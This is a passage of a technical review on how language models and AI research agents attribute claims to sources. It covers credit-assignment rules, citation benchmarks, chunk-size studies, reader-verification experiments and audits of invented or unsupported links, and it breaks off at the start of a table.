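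The same problem affects methods that trace which sources influenced a model's answer. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind AI search results, therefore avoids scoring sources by removing them one at a time. *ContextCite* (2024), which estimates influence by removing parts of the context, may also work poorly when many sources contain the same information, because the response would change only if all of them were removed.

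The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit more fairly. It adds the sources one by one in every possible order and averages how much each contributes. With two sources, A and B, A gets ½ if either source is enough alone, because it contributes everything when added first and nothing when added second. A also gets ½ if the statement needs both sources, because it then contributes everything only when added second.

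| Test | A and B each suffice | The statement needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Does A support the statement alone? | Yes | No |
| Does the statement lose support without A? | No | Yes |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it can't show whether one page is enough. The other two tests can show this when used together.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, combined these two tests in ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. ALCE joins all the passages cited for a sentence and uses an entailment model to judge whether they support it together. If they don't, none of the citations earns credit. If they do, a citation *c* in the set *C* still loses credit if it is irrelevant to the sentence *s*, which means that

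φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

Here φ is 1 if the model judges that the passages support the sentence, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together support it. Passage 2 is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence on its own and passages 4 and 5 together do.

Under this rule, two articles that each support the statement on their own both count as valid citations, and so do two articles that each supply one step of the reasoning. ALCE deliberately doesn't require a minimal set of citations, because people often cite redundant sources to make a claim more credible, and readers may welcome them on important matters such as medical advice.

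Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule works less well when sources partly overlap. In the earlier example about the benefits of cycling, page A covers cardiovascular health and page B covers cholesterol. Suppose we add a page F that also covers cardiovascular health. None of the three supports the whole sentence alone. B and F are enough without A, and A and B are enough without F, so the rule counts both A and F as irrelevant. Only B counts as relevant, and precision is 1/3, even though removing both A and F would leave half of the sentence without a source. This is the same mistake as removing one source at a time, but for part of a sentence.

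A better rule might give credit to every citation that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Here the sets are {A, B} and {B, F}, so all three citations would count, as they do under Liu and colleagues' rule for partial support. Checking this takes little computation with three citations. However, a system could cite ten pages on cardiovascular health and receive full credit for all of them.

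### Can automatic judges recognise joint support?

ALCE's rule needs a judge that can tell full support from partial support. To test whether judges can do this, Hu and colleagues built the 161,174 examples in CAQA from a knowledge graph. They took questions with known answers, extended many of them so that the answer depended on several facts, and collected the facts that lead to each answer. Deleting some facts gave partial support, replacing the answer gave a contradiction, and choosing unrelated facts gave irrelevant evidence. ChatGPT then rewrote the facts as citations.

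The judges had to classify each example as supported, partly supported, contradicted or irrelevant. The table shows micro-F1, roughly the percentage of correct verdicts. The first four models received a few worked examples, and Hu and colleagues trained the last one on CAQA.

| Judge | One source | Separate parts | Shared entity | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.5 | 55.9 | 47.3 | 49.2 |
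| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 52.9 | 44.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 63.5 | 59.2 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 62.6 | 58.9 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, trained on CAQA | 95.3 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 85.0 |

The GPT models did much worse when support came from several sources. The two large open models did about equally well on all four forms, but they were weaker than the GPT models on single sources.

Partial support was the hardest category, with a best F1 score of 0.52 among models not trained on CAQA. Judges often accepted it as full support because the answer and the citation shared keywords. In one example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the citation only lists him among the film's stars. On 200 partly supported answers, human annotators found that the citations supported 58% of the facts, while the figure based on GPT-4's verdicts was 84%.

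Training on CAQA seems to solve the problem, but mostly for examples built the same way. On 215 human-labelled answers from ALCE, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.38 after training on CAQA, compared with 0.36 for an existing judge based on the same model. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would surely do better.

ALCE's rule can also penalize a careful system when the judge relies on its own knowledge. Suppose an answer about the coup cites both documents. A judge that already has the information that Kinshasa is the capital may accept the report of the coup alone as full support. The document about the capital then counts as irrelevant, and the system loses precision for citing it, even though many readers need it.

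### Do models cite every source they need?

In 2024, Patel and colleagues treated the difficulty of citing several sources mainly as a shortage of training data. They had a language model expand short answers into cited paragraphs and add both supporting and distracting sources to questions that had only one source. Training on this data improved citations on several benchmarks. The generated text had flaws, though. In one example, the source dates a tennis player's French Open title to 1994, but the generated paragraph gives 1995.

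They also found that a small fine-tuned model could pick the right sources for over 97% of questions in HotpotQA, where each question requires information from two paragraphs. CiteControl shows that citing several sources is harder than this result suggests.

Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish response failure from citation failure. If a model dates the coup to 1960, none of its documents can support that answer, so its citations are bound to be incomplete. This is a response failure. If the model gives the right date but doesn't cite the document about the capital, it is a citation failure. The two need different remedies, and a score that mixes them can't show which remedy a system needs.

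CiteControl uses four datasets in which the correct answer and the necessary documents are known in advance, so it doesn't need an automatic judge. Models receive about 20 documents per question. In RepliQA and BoolQ-M, one document is enough. MuSiQue uses chains of two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, and NeoQA uses shorter chains and time-span questions based on invented news articles. Recall is the share of necessary documents that the model cites. Only a limited number of citations count, so citing everything doesn't help.

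The current version covers 18 models. These are some of the results, with recall calculated only for questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | RepliQA recall | BoolQ-M recall | MuSiQue recall | NeoQA recall | MuSiQue questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 68.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 | 54.4% |
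| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 11.5% |

When only one document is necessary, all models above 3 billion parameters cite it almost every time. When a chain of documents is necessary, even GPT-5.2 misses some, and Llama-3.3-70B misses about half. A standard search model did better than Llama on MuSiQue, with a recall of 70.4, although it had the advantage of searching with both the question and the correct answer.

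Including the wrong answers lowers GPT-5.2's recall on MuSiQue from 87.0 to 80.2 and Qwen3-32B's from 76.1 to 62.5, so an ordinary citation score would partly reflect response failure. But excluding them means that each model's recall is based on a different set of questions, and Llama-3.3-70B's covers fewer than a third of the questions. Recall also gives credit for citing half a chain of evidence, which doesn't support the answer for a reader who lacks the other half.

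Models most often cite the last document in the chain, which contains the answer word for word, and recall is lower for the earlier ones. The lack of a word-for-word match in the earlier documents doesn't explain this on its own, because the answers in BoolQ-M are just "yes" or "no" and most models still cite the right document. Models seem to miss the earlier documents because another document states the answer explicitly. On NeoQA, most models cited more of the necessary documents for time spans, where no document contains the answer, than for chains.

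Most models also stopped after too few citations on MuSiQue and NeoQA. Their later citations were less accurate than their earlier ones, except with the GPT models.

### Using attention to find missing citations

Buchmann and Gurevych's remedy, Citention, uses information that the model already produces while writing. Language models contain many attention heads, components that weigh how much each earlier word matters for the next one. If the heads give a lot of weight to a document while the model writes an answer, that document is a plausible source, even if the model doesn't cite it. For a response *r* and a document *d*, the score is

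*M*(*r*, *d*) = Σ θₕ *M*ₕ(*r*, *d*)

where *M*ₕ is the attention that head *h* gives to the document and θₕ is the weight of that head. They compared three ways to set the weights. One treats all heads equally. Another uses only the 16 or 32 heads that best pick out relevant documents in training examples. The third learns weights that predict how much the response would change if a document were removed.

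The full method adds the attention scores to the model's probability of citing each document and to scores from two search methods, then cites the documents with the highest totals. On MuSiQue, attention helped the larger Qwen models most in finding the document that contains the answer, while the search methods, which also use the question, were better at finding the first document in the chain.

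They tested six models on CiteControl and two other datasets, one of questions about scientific papers and one of summaries of government reports. The combination improved on the model's own citations in every case except Qwen3-32B on the government reports. The average relative gain was at least 5% for every model; a 5% gain would raise a score of 60 to 63. On the two other datasets, attention alone gained at least 10% on average, and adding the other signals didn't always help.

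The improvement may come partly from selecting a set number of documents, which on CiteControl depends on the question. This means the method can't stop too early, unlike the models, which often do. A deployed system wouldn't know how many documents a chain needs. It would also need access to the model's attention, which the companies behind closed models such as GPT-5.2 don't provide.

### Grouping the same claim across documents

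Guan's method, CAMS, chooses sources before it writes. It summarises several news articles on the same event in five steps:

1. A language model extracts claims from each article, each with a word-for-word quote, and a program finds the quote in the article.
2. The system groups claims that mean the same thing and flags claims that contradict each other.
3. It selects the groups that matter most and that their quotes support.
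4. The language model writes the summary from these groups and ends each sentence with their labels.
5. An entailment model checks every sentence against its quotes, and the system repairs or drops those that fail.

Grouping claims lets the system cite several sources for one statement. The system first looks for claims with similar wording and meaning. Because "30 killed" and "47 killed" look very similar, it merges two claims only if each entails the other. Without this check, the share of correctly matched pairs fell from 90% to 71%. The merged group keeps the quotes from all its articles, so a sentence about the Class I recall automatically cites all three articles.

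To test this, Guan used 450 statements that human annotators had matched to passages in at least two articles. The table compares CAMS with Attribute First, an earlier method that picks passages before writing, and with a control that always cites the two highest-scoring documents.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMS | 64 | 75 | 69 |
| Always cite two | 57 | 55 | 56 |
| Attribute First | 38 | 61 | 47 |
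| CAMS without grouping | 31 | 62 | 41 |

The control shows how well a system can score just by citing more. It beats Attribute First on recall, so a recall of 64 alone wouldn't be impressive, but CAMS also has much higher precision. Without grouping, CAMS's recall falls below Attribute First's, which is good evidence that grouping explains the gain. CAMS costs about eight times as much as writing the summary in one step.

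The result mostly concerns sources that each support a statement on their own, because two claims that entail each other have the same content. CAMS can also combine sources that support different parts of a sentence, since a sentence may cite several groups, but grouping doesn't link facts into a chain or compute new ones. It therefore solves the less urgent problem, because leaving out a second article about the recall only reduces corroboration, while leaving out a link in a chain can leave the answer without support.

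CAMS's treatment of conflicts may be more valuable. On 245 news stories with known disagreements, CAMS presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for a model that wrote the summary in one step. In the recall story, the one-step summary linked the impurity to a supplier and cited the article with the company's explanation. That article supports the claim, but a reader who opened it would not learn that the FDA had traced the contamination to the company's own plant.

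## How long a passage should a citation point to?

A citation can point to a few words, a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. This choice is separate from how finely one divides the model's own text, because a five-word claim may depend on a full page of the source.

The usual argument for short passages is that readers can check them faster. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, estimated the difference using news summaries in which people had marked the supporting text. To check a single fact, a reader must read an average of 128 characters if the citation points to the exact words, 279 if it points to whole sentences, and 4,680 if it points to whole documents.

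Shorter passages do save people time, though less than those figures suggest. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether an AI tool had extracted facts correctly from articles about threatened animals. Participants who had the whole article took 46 seconds per correct judgment and were right 85.7% of the time. Those who saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording took 33 seconds and were right 83.1% of the time, a difference in accuracy that could be chance. They were a little too suspicious, accepting 65% of the answers when about 70% were correct. The study didn't test single sentences.

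A short passage can also leave out something the reader needs. Suppose an article gives George Harrison's birth date in one sentence and continues, "His debut solo album came out in November 1968." On its own, the second sentence doesn't tell the reader whose album it was. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls for citations shorter than a sentence, but for this reason it requires them to be sufficient as well as concise.

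### Chunks of 1 to 32 sentences

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested whether models cite better when each citation points to a longer passage. They gave 585 questions about long documents to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. Each model received the complete document, split into numbered chunks, and had to cite the supporting chunks by number after each statement. The researchers varied only the chunk size, which was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences.

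Longer chunks put more text behind each citation, which could make them look better for the wrong reason. The researchers therefore grouped statements by the total amount of text cited and compared chunk sizes only within a group:

sentences cited = number of chunks cited × sentences per chunk

A statement that cites eight single sentences thus competes with one that cites a single chunk of eight.

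A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored the citations. Precision is the share of cited chunks that contain some key information from the statement. Recall is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited chunks together support the statement fully, partly or not at all. The table gives citation F1 for the shortest chunks in each group, then for the best size, with that size in brackets.

| Sentences cited | Shortest chunk | Llama 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
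|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 1 sentence | 0.46 → 0.56 (4) | 0.56 → 0.73 (4) | 0.51 → 0.69 (4) | 0.51 → 0.75 (4) |
| 8–15 | 1 sentence | 0.38 → 0.63 (4) | 0.45 → 0.69 (8) | 0.37 → 0.67 (8) | 0.50 → 0.76 (8) |
| 16–31 | 2 sentences | 0.54 → 0.55 (8) | 0.55 → 0.74 (16) | 0.40 → 0.68 (4) | 0.39 → 0.77 (8) |
| 32–63 | 4 sentences | 0.45 → 0.64 (16) | 0.61 → 0.85 (8) | 0.50 → 0.69 (32) | 0.72 → 0.75 (16) |

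The shortest chunks scored below the best size in all 16 comparisons, and the median gain from using the best size instead was 40%. The best size was four or eight sentences, roughly a paragraph, in 12 of the comparisons. In the last two rows, the shortest chunks are two or four sentences long, because models rarely cite that much text one sentence at a time. In the eight comparisons that start from single sentences, the median gain was 50%.

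When each model moved from single sentences to its best chunk size overall, citation F1 rose by 18 to 59%, while answer correctness changed little, by between −2.3% and +4.4%. Correctness fell by 14 to 22% in some groups, but those figures are less reliable because the judge gave each answer a single correctness score, and one answer's statements can fall into several groups.

The best size also depends on the task. When Llama 70B cited 16 to 31 sentences, four-sentence chunks worked best for questions that combine facts from separate Wikipedia articles, and 16-sentence chunks worked best for summaries of government reports, where the evidence tends to span long passages. A statement that combines facts from different documents still needs several citations, because a chunk can't extend across documents.

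### What a single sentence loses

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a statement about someone called Alberic III. The evidence is in three consecutive sentences. One names him, and the reader needs the other two to connect him to the relationship that the statement reports. With single-sentence chunks, the model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with his name, which doesn't support the statement. With longer chunks, one citation covered all three sentences and supported the statement.

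The model could have cited all three sentences, so the single-sentence format didn't force this mistake. It found the right place in the document but missed the neighbouring sentences. The researchers suspect that splitting a text into sentences breaks up the context that models use to combine information, and that this affects larger models more because they are better at combining it. They didn't test that explanation directly, but a longer chunk fixes the citation whatever the cause.

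### How much of the gain is real?

Some of the gain comes from how precision is counted. Suppose that one of eight consecutive sentences supports a claim and the model cites all eight. If each sentence is its own chunk, precision is 1/8 and F1 is 0.22, but if all eight form one chunk, both are 1, even though the reader gets exactly the same text. When GPT-OSS-120B cited 16 to 31 sentences, its precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks, and it's hard to know how much of that rise came from better citing.

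Recall doesn't have this bias, because the judge reads all the cited text together. Wang and colleagues point out that recall fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 comparisons, so lenient counting can't explain the whole pattern. This is good evidence against very long chunks, but it does little to show that short ones are bad, since recall peaked at one or two sentences in 9 of the 16.

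The peak at four to eight sentences is also less clear than it looks. A statement that cites four to seven sentences can't use a chunk of eight, and in 9 of the 16 comparisons the best size was the largest that would fit. In the last two rows of the table, where there was room for longer chunks, a chunk of four or eight sentences was best in only four of the eight comparisons.

Controlling for the total amount of cited text also has drawbacks. It excludes statements that cite exactly one sentence, since no longer chunk can match that amount, even though citing one well-chosen sentence is the purpose of sentence-level citation. The remaining statements may differ in difficulty. A model that cites nine separate sentences is probably dealing with a harder claim than one that cites a single chunk of eight.

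The gains in the table also depend on picking the best passage size after seeing the scores. In a fairer test, the researchers chose one size for each of the four datasets using half of the questions, then applied it to the other half. F1 was 16 to 30% higher than with single sentences, and 23% higher on average, which was 73% of the gain from picking the size in hindsight. This test didn't hold the amount of cited text constant, but 23% is probably the better estimate of how much a real system's F1 would improve.

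Chunk size can change which model ranks first. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, GPT-OSS-20B ranked first with two-sentence chunks, followed by Llama 8B, Llama 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. With 16-sentence chunks, GPT-OSS-120B ranked first and Llama 8B last. Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with sentence-level citations would rank Llama 8B above Llama 70B and GPT-OSS-120B.

In the paper's own test on held-out questions, single-sentence chunks ranked the models in the expected order: 0.63 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.52 for Llama 70B and 0.47 for Llama 8B. The reversal appears in one group of statements, where the 95% confidence interval for Llama 70B's score runs from 0.22 to 0.61. It is a good reason to be careful when comparing scores from benchmarks with different chunk sizes, but it is not yet evidence that existing rankings are wrong.

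The judge is a smaller worry. It agreed exactly with the researchers' ratings on 81% of 200 statements, though agreement beyond chance was lower for long chunks (0.64) than for short ones (0.78). Its instructions also tell it to rate a statement as fully supported if "most" of the information is supported, which is a looser standard than AIS. Every model received the complete document, so the results don't cover systems whose search misses part of the evidence.

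The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody measured how long readers take to check citations. When models cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement, only 30 to 39% of those sentences were relevant, so a reader would have to look through about nine sentences to find three useful ones. While rating the 200 statements, the researchers felt that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and that with citations of 16 or more, most of the work was finding the relevant part. This is only an impression, but it fits the case for citing something close to a paragraph.

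### Letting the reader choose

A system can't know in advance which part of an answer a reader will doubt. LAQuer, short for Localized Attribution Queries, therefore waits for the reader to highlight some words in the answer and then finds the matching words in the source. In Hirsch and colleagues' example, an answer about labelling genetically modified food includes the words "They deserve to know what they are eating", and the reader highlights only those. The system then works in three steps:

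1. A language model rewrites the highlighted words as a standalone sentence: "Consumers deserve to know what they are eating."
2. GPT-4o copies out the shortest passages that together support this sentence. If the answer already has citations, it searches only the cited text.
3. A program finds the copied words in the source, allowing for small differences. If it can't, the system retries up to five times, then falls back on the original citation or, if there is none, on all the documents.

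The test used 65 summaries of news articles and 45 answers to questions. No readers took part, so GPT-4o split each summary or answer into facts, and a program marked the corresponding words as if someone had highlighted them. An entailment model then checked whether the source text supported each rewritten fact. The table compares the original source text with the passages that LAQuer picked out. Lengths exclude common words such as "the".

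| Original source text | Task | Facts supported: original → LAQuer | Words to read: original → LAQuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents, no citations | News summaries | 85% → 50% | 1,682 → 32 |
| All documents, no citations | Questions | 71% → 65% | 4,637 → 38 |
| Cited documents | News summaries | 75% → 44% | 979 → 42 |
| Cited documents | Questions | 56% → 53% | 2,346 → 42 |
| Short passages for each sentence | News summaries | 58% → 42% | 33 → 15 |
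| Short passages for each sentence | Questions | 84% → 70% | 43 → 17 |

LAQuer's passages are far shorter, and for questions the loss of support is often small. For news summaries, the passages supported half of the facts at best. A small check by the researchers, with 20 examples in each setting, was less favourable. When LAQuer started from whole documents, the share of supported facts fell from 91% to 60% for questions and from 92% to 39% for summaries. Replacing the second step with a method that matched the internal representations of a small Llama model did far worse, supporting only 10 to 38% of facts.

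Hirsch and colleagues found that the selected passages often left out the document's broader theme. As in the Alberic III problem, the system finds the words that state the fact but drops the words that show who or what it is about. The short quotes in the clinical study left out details in much the same way.

### A paragraph with the key words highlighted

A system could combine the two approaches by citing a paragraph and, when the reader selects a fact, highlighting the words in it that matter most. For Harrison's age, it would highlight his birth date and the album's release date, with his name still in view. LAQuer's omissions would then matter less, because the missing context would usually be a line or two away. An evaluator could judge support on the whole paragraph and score the highlight separately, to avoid treating a long citation as more precise than it is.

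Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, built something close to this for scientific papers. The reader clicks a cited sentence, chooses one of its subclaims and sees short excerpts for and against it. Each excerpt opens highlighted in the original paper. Fifteen students used the system for one claim and a chatbot with access to the same papers for another, then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. An independent grader gave the rewrites an average of 4.0 with the system and 2.9 with the chatbot. Participants opened a median of 20 excerpts in the source, and six clearly read other parts of a paper as well. The system also explained each excerpt and sorted the evidence, so the highlighting may explain only part of the difference. The system was also too slow for live use.

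Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested highlighting more directly in *PageGuide*, a larger study in which 92 students checked an AI system's answers about web pages, with and without links to evidence highlighted on the page. When the task was to find facts on a long page, correct judgments rose from 53% to 62% with highlights, while the average time barely changed (77 seconds without highlights, 75 with them). Highlighting on a full page may therefore help people check more accurately, but not much faster.

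Highlights can also make people too trusting. In Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues' *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to maths and reading questions. Those who saw highlights were about a quarter faster but correctly judged only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% for those who saw plain text. With PageGuide, accuracy on wrong answers rose from 60% to 70%. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of highlights. *HoT* coloured facts in the answer to match facts in the question, which can make a wrong answer look well supported. PageGuide took people to the evidence on the original page, where they could read the text around it.

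## Has progress on short answers carried over to long texts?

Bohnet and colleagues expected progress on attributing short answers to carry over to longer text. If they were right, methods that do better on short answers should usually do better on long texts too, and attribution in long texts should improve as it improves in short answers. A low score on long texts alone wouldn't refute this, because attribution there may be improving from a lower starting point.

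The evidence is indirect. None of the studies below gave the same systems both short-answer and long-text tasks, year after year, with the same judges, which would be the cleanest test.

### Short answers in 2022

Bohnet and colleagues compared three designs on 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Five raters judged each answer with its passage.

- Retrieve-then-read systems search Wikipedia for the question. A model then reads the passages, writes an answer and cites one of them.
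- Post-hoc retrieval systems answer from memory, then search for a passage using both the question and the answer.
- LLM-as-retriever systems produce an answer and the address of a Wikipedia page from memory, and a keyword search picks a paragraph from that page.

| System | Answer matches the reference | Supported, according to AutoAIS | Supported, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 41.1% | 66.3% | 65.5% |
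| Retrieve-then-read, AutoAIS picks the passage | 53.3% | – | 71.4% |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 49.5% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Post-hoc retrieval, AutoAIS picks the passage | 49.5% | – | 59.0% |
| Post-hoc retrieval, keyword search and 64 training examples | 39.5% | 41.9% | 48.6% |
| LLM-as-retriever | 50.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% |

The winning design used a model with 3 billion parameters, while the others used one with 540 billion. But it needed a full set of training questions, and it depended heavily on good search, scoring 17 points higher with a neural search model than with keyword search.

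The LLM-as-retriever system matched the reference answer more often than the basic retrieve-then-read system, but its passages supported its answers much less often.

Exact match, the usual score for question answering, had a correlation of only 0.45 with the human ratings across systems, partly because it doesn't take the passage into account. It also rejects good answers that use different words from the reference, are more up to date, or are one of several possible answers. The basic retrieve-then-read system had support for 65.5% of its answers but matched the reference on 41.1%, so at least 24% of its answers were supported and still counted as wrong.

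AutoAIS could match the raters closely across systems (a correlation of 0.96) and still be unreliable on single questions because errors average out. Suppose a judge gets 15% of its verdicts wrong, for supported and unsupported answers alike. If raters find support for a share *p* of a system's answers, the judge will report

0.85*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*) = 0.15 + 0.7*p*

This rises linearly with *p*, so over enough questions the judge would rank every system correctly even with about one in seven verdicts wrong. AutoAIS's errors were slightly less even, since it scored some of the weaker systems several points too low, but this didn't change the ranking.

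### The first audit of long answers

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines and had 34 trained annotators judge the responses. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

| Search engine | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
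|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat lowers the first average considerably. The other three engines average 65%, about the same as the basic retrieve-then-read system on short answers.

The engines with the most accurate citations got the lowest ratings for usefulness, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues think copying explains this. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which almost guarantees an accurate citation, but the copied text was sometimes irrelevant. When a user asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based on only four engines, whose usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3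 points.

The audit also comes closest to a direct test of the hypothesis, because the same engines answered both simple and open questions. Citations fully supported 63.4% of sentences when a Google query had a short answer on Wikipedia, 53.6% when Wikipedia had only a longer passage as an answer, and 44.3% for essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Citation precision fell less, from 77.4% for the questions with short answers to 67.8% for the essay questions.

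So skill on simple questions carried over only partly to essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that search is the cause, since no web page directly answers an essay question and the engine adds claims it can't source. The engines wrote full responses even to the simple questions, so the drop is probably due more to the kind of question than to the length of the text.

### Research agents

By 2025, companies were offering research agents, which run many web searches and write a long report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these agents on 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A language model extracted each statement with its link from the reports, opened the linked page and judged whether it supported the statement.

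The share of citations that passed was 90.2% for Perplexity Deep Research, 83.6% for Grok Deeper Search, 81.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 78.0% for OpenAI Deep Research. The Gemini agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, and Grok averaged 8. These percentages measure precision, so a statement with no link doesn't count against the agent. They should be compared with Liu and colleagues' 74.5%, not the much lower 51.5% from 2023, so the improvement is modest.

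A year later, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, got much lower scores on questions drawn partly from the same benchmark. They tested 14 models with web search and checked three things about each citation: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
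|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The links in a report nearly always lead to working pages on the right subject, which is enough to make the report look well sourced. But for many of these models, the linked page supports the sentence that cites it only about half the time.

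Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 7 points. This suggests that general progress in language models doesn't automatically improve attribution in long texts.

The method probably underestimates how well models cite their sources. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model that writes three sentences of background and then cites a source for the fourth may fail three times. The relevance judge also reads only 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check reads the same extract, it will miss any support further down the page.

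Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. With 2 calls, the cited page supported the facts in 78.6% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With 150 calls, the figures were 16.7% and 57.9%, an average drop of 42 percentage points, though nearly all links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The team concludes that too much material overwhelms the models.

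That may well be right, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The starting points could be based on very few checks, since 11 supported sentences out of 14 would give 78.6%. Also, in the main test, where leading models made 73 to 211 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, well above its scores at 70 to 150 calls in this test.

*DRACO* (2026) is often mentioned alongside these benchmarks but doesn't measure the share of supported statements. It grades reports against a list of criteria for each task, and citation quality is one of four dimensions. Perplexity's own agent came first in every dimension, but the tasks came from requests to that same agent.

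In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a subject a report covers. They built 144 tasks from Wikipedia, each with a hidden list of relationships that a good report might mention, and tested 16 agents. Claude Opus 5 had the highest coverage at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0%. A report gets credit for mentioning a relationship whether or not it cites a source, so coverage doesn't measure how many statements are supported. It is still a useful check on citation scores, because an agent can raise those by writing less.

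### Links to pages that don't exist

Some citations fail because there is no page to read. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in existing reports and answers that ten models and agents had written for Du and colleagues' tasks. Between 5 and 18% of the links didn't work. The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see whether the page had once existed. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy, which was the case for 3 to 13% of all links.

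| System | Dead links | Of all links: once real | Of all links: apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links a lower bound, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page it never saved would count as invented. They also report that research agents invent links more than twice as often as models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). The 10.7% average comes mostly from the Gemini agent, which produced nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the models with ordinary search.

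Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links, the share of broken ones fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it, but nearly all of those seem to be real. A much smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

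Another remedy is to cite only from a fixed collection. Asta, a research assistant from the institute Ai2, draws on a library of scientific papers, and *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that only a few citations in its reports did not lead to a source. Asta also labels a claim "LLM memory" when it has no retrieved passage for it, so readers know which claims to treat with care.

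None of this helps when a cited page exists but doesn't support the statement. In Onweller and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, but the pages it cited supported the facts less than half the time.

### Where the errors come from

A research agent is usually several models working in sequence. Searchers find and shorten pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A fact can change or lose its source at any of these steps.

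*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced such errors in three open-source systems on 20 of Du and colleagues' tasks. In reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each step, a language model compared a sample of the output with the step's input. It looked for invented content, reliance on uncited input, and citations that the step had dropped or carried over incompletely.

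| Step | Mistakes in AI-Q | Mistakes in MS-Agent | Mistakes in TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
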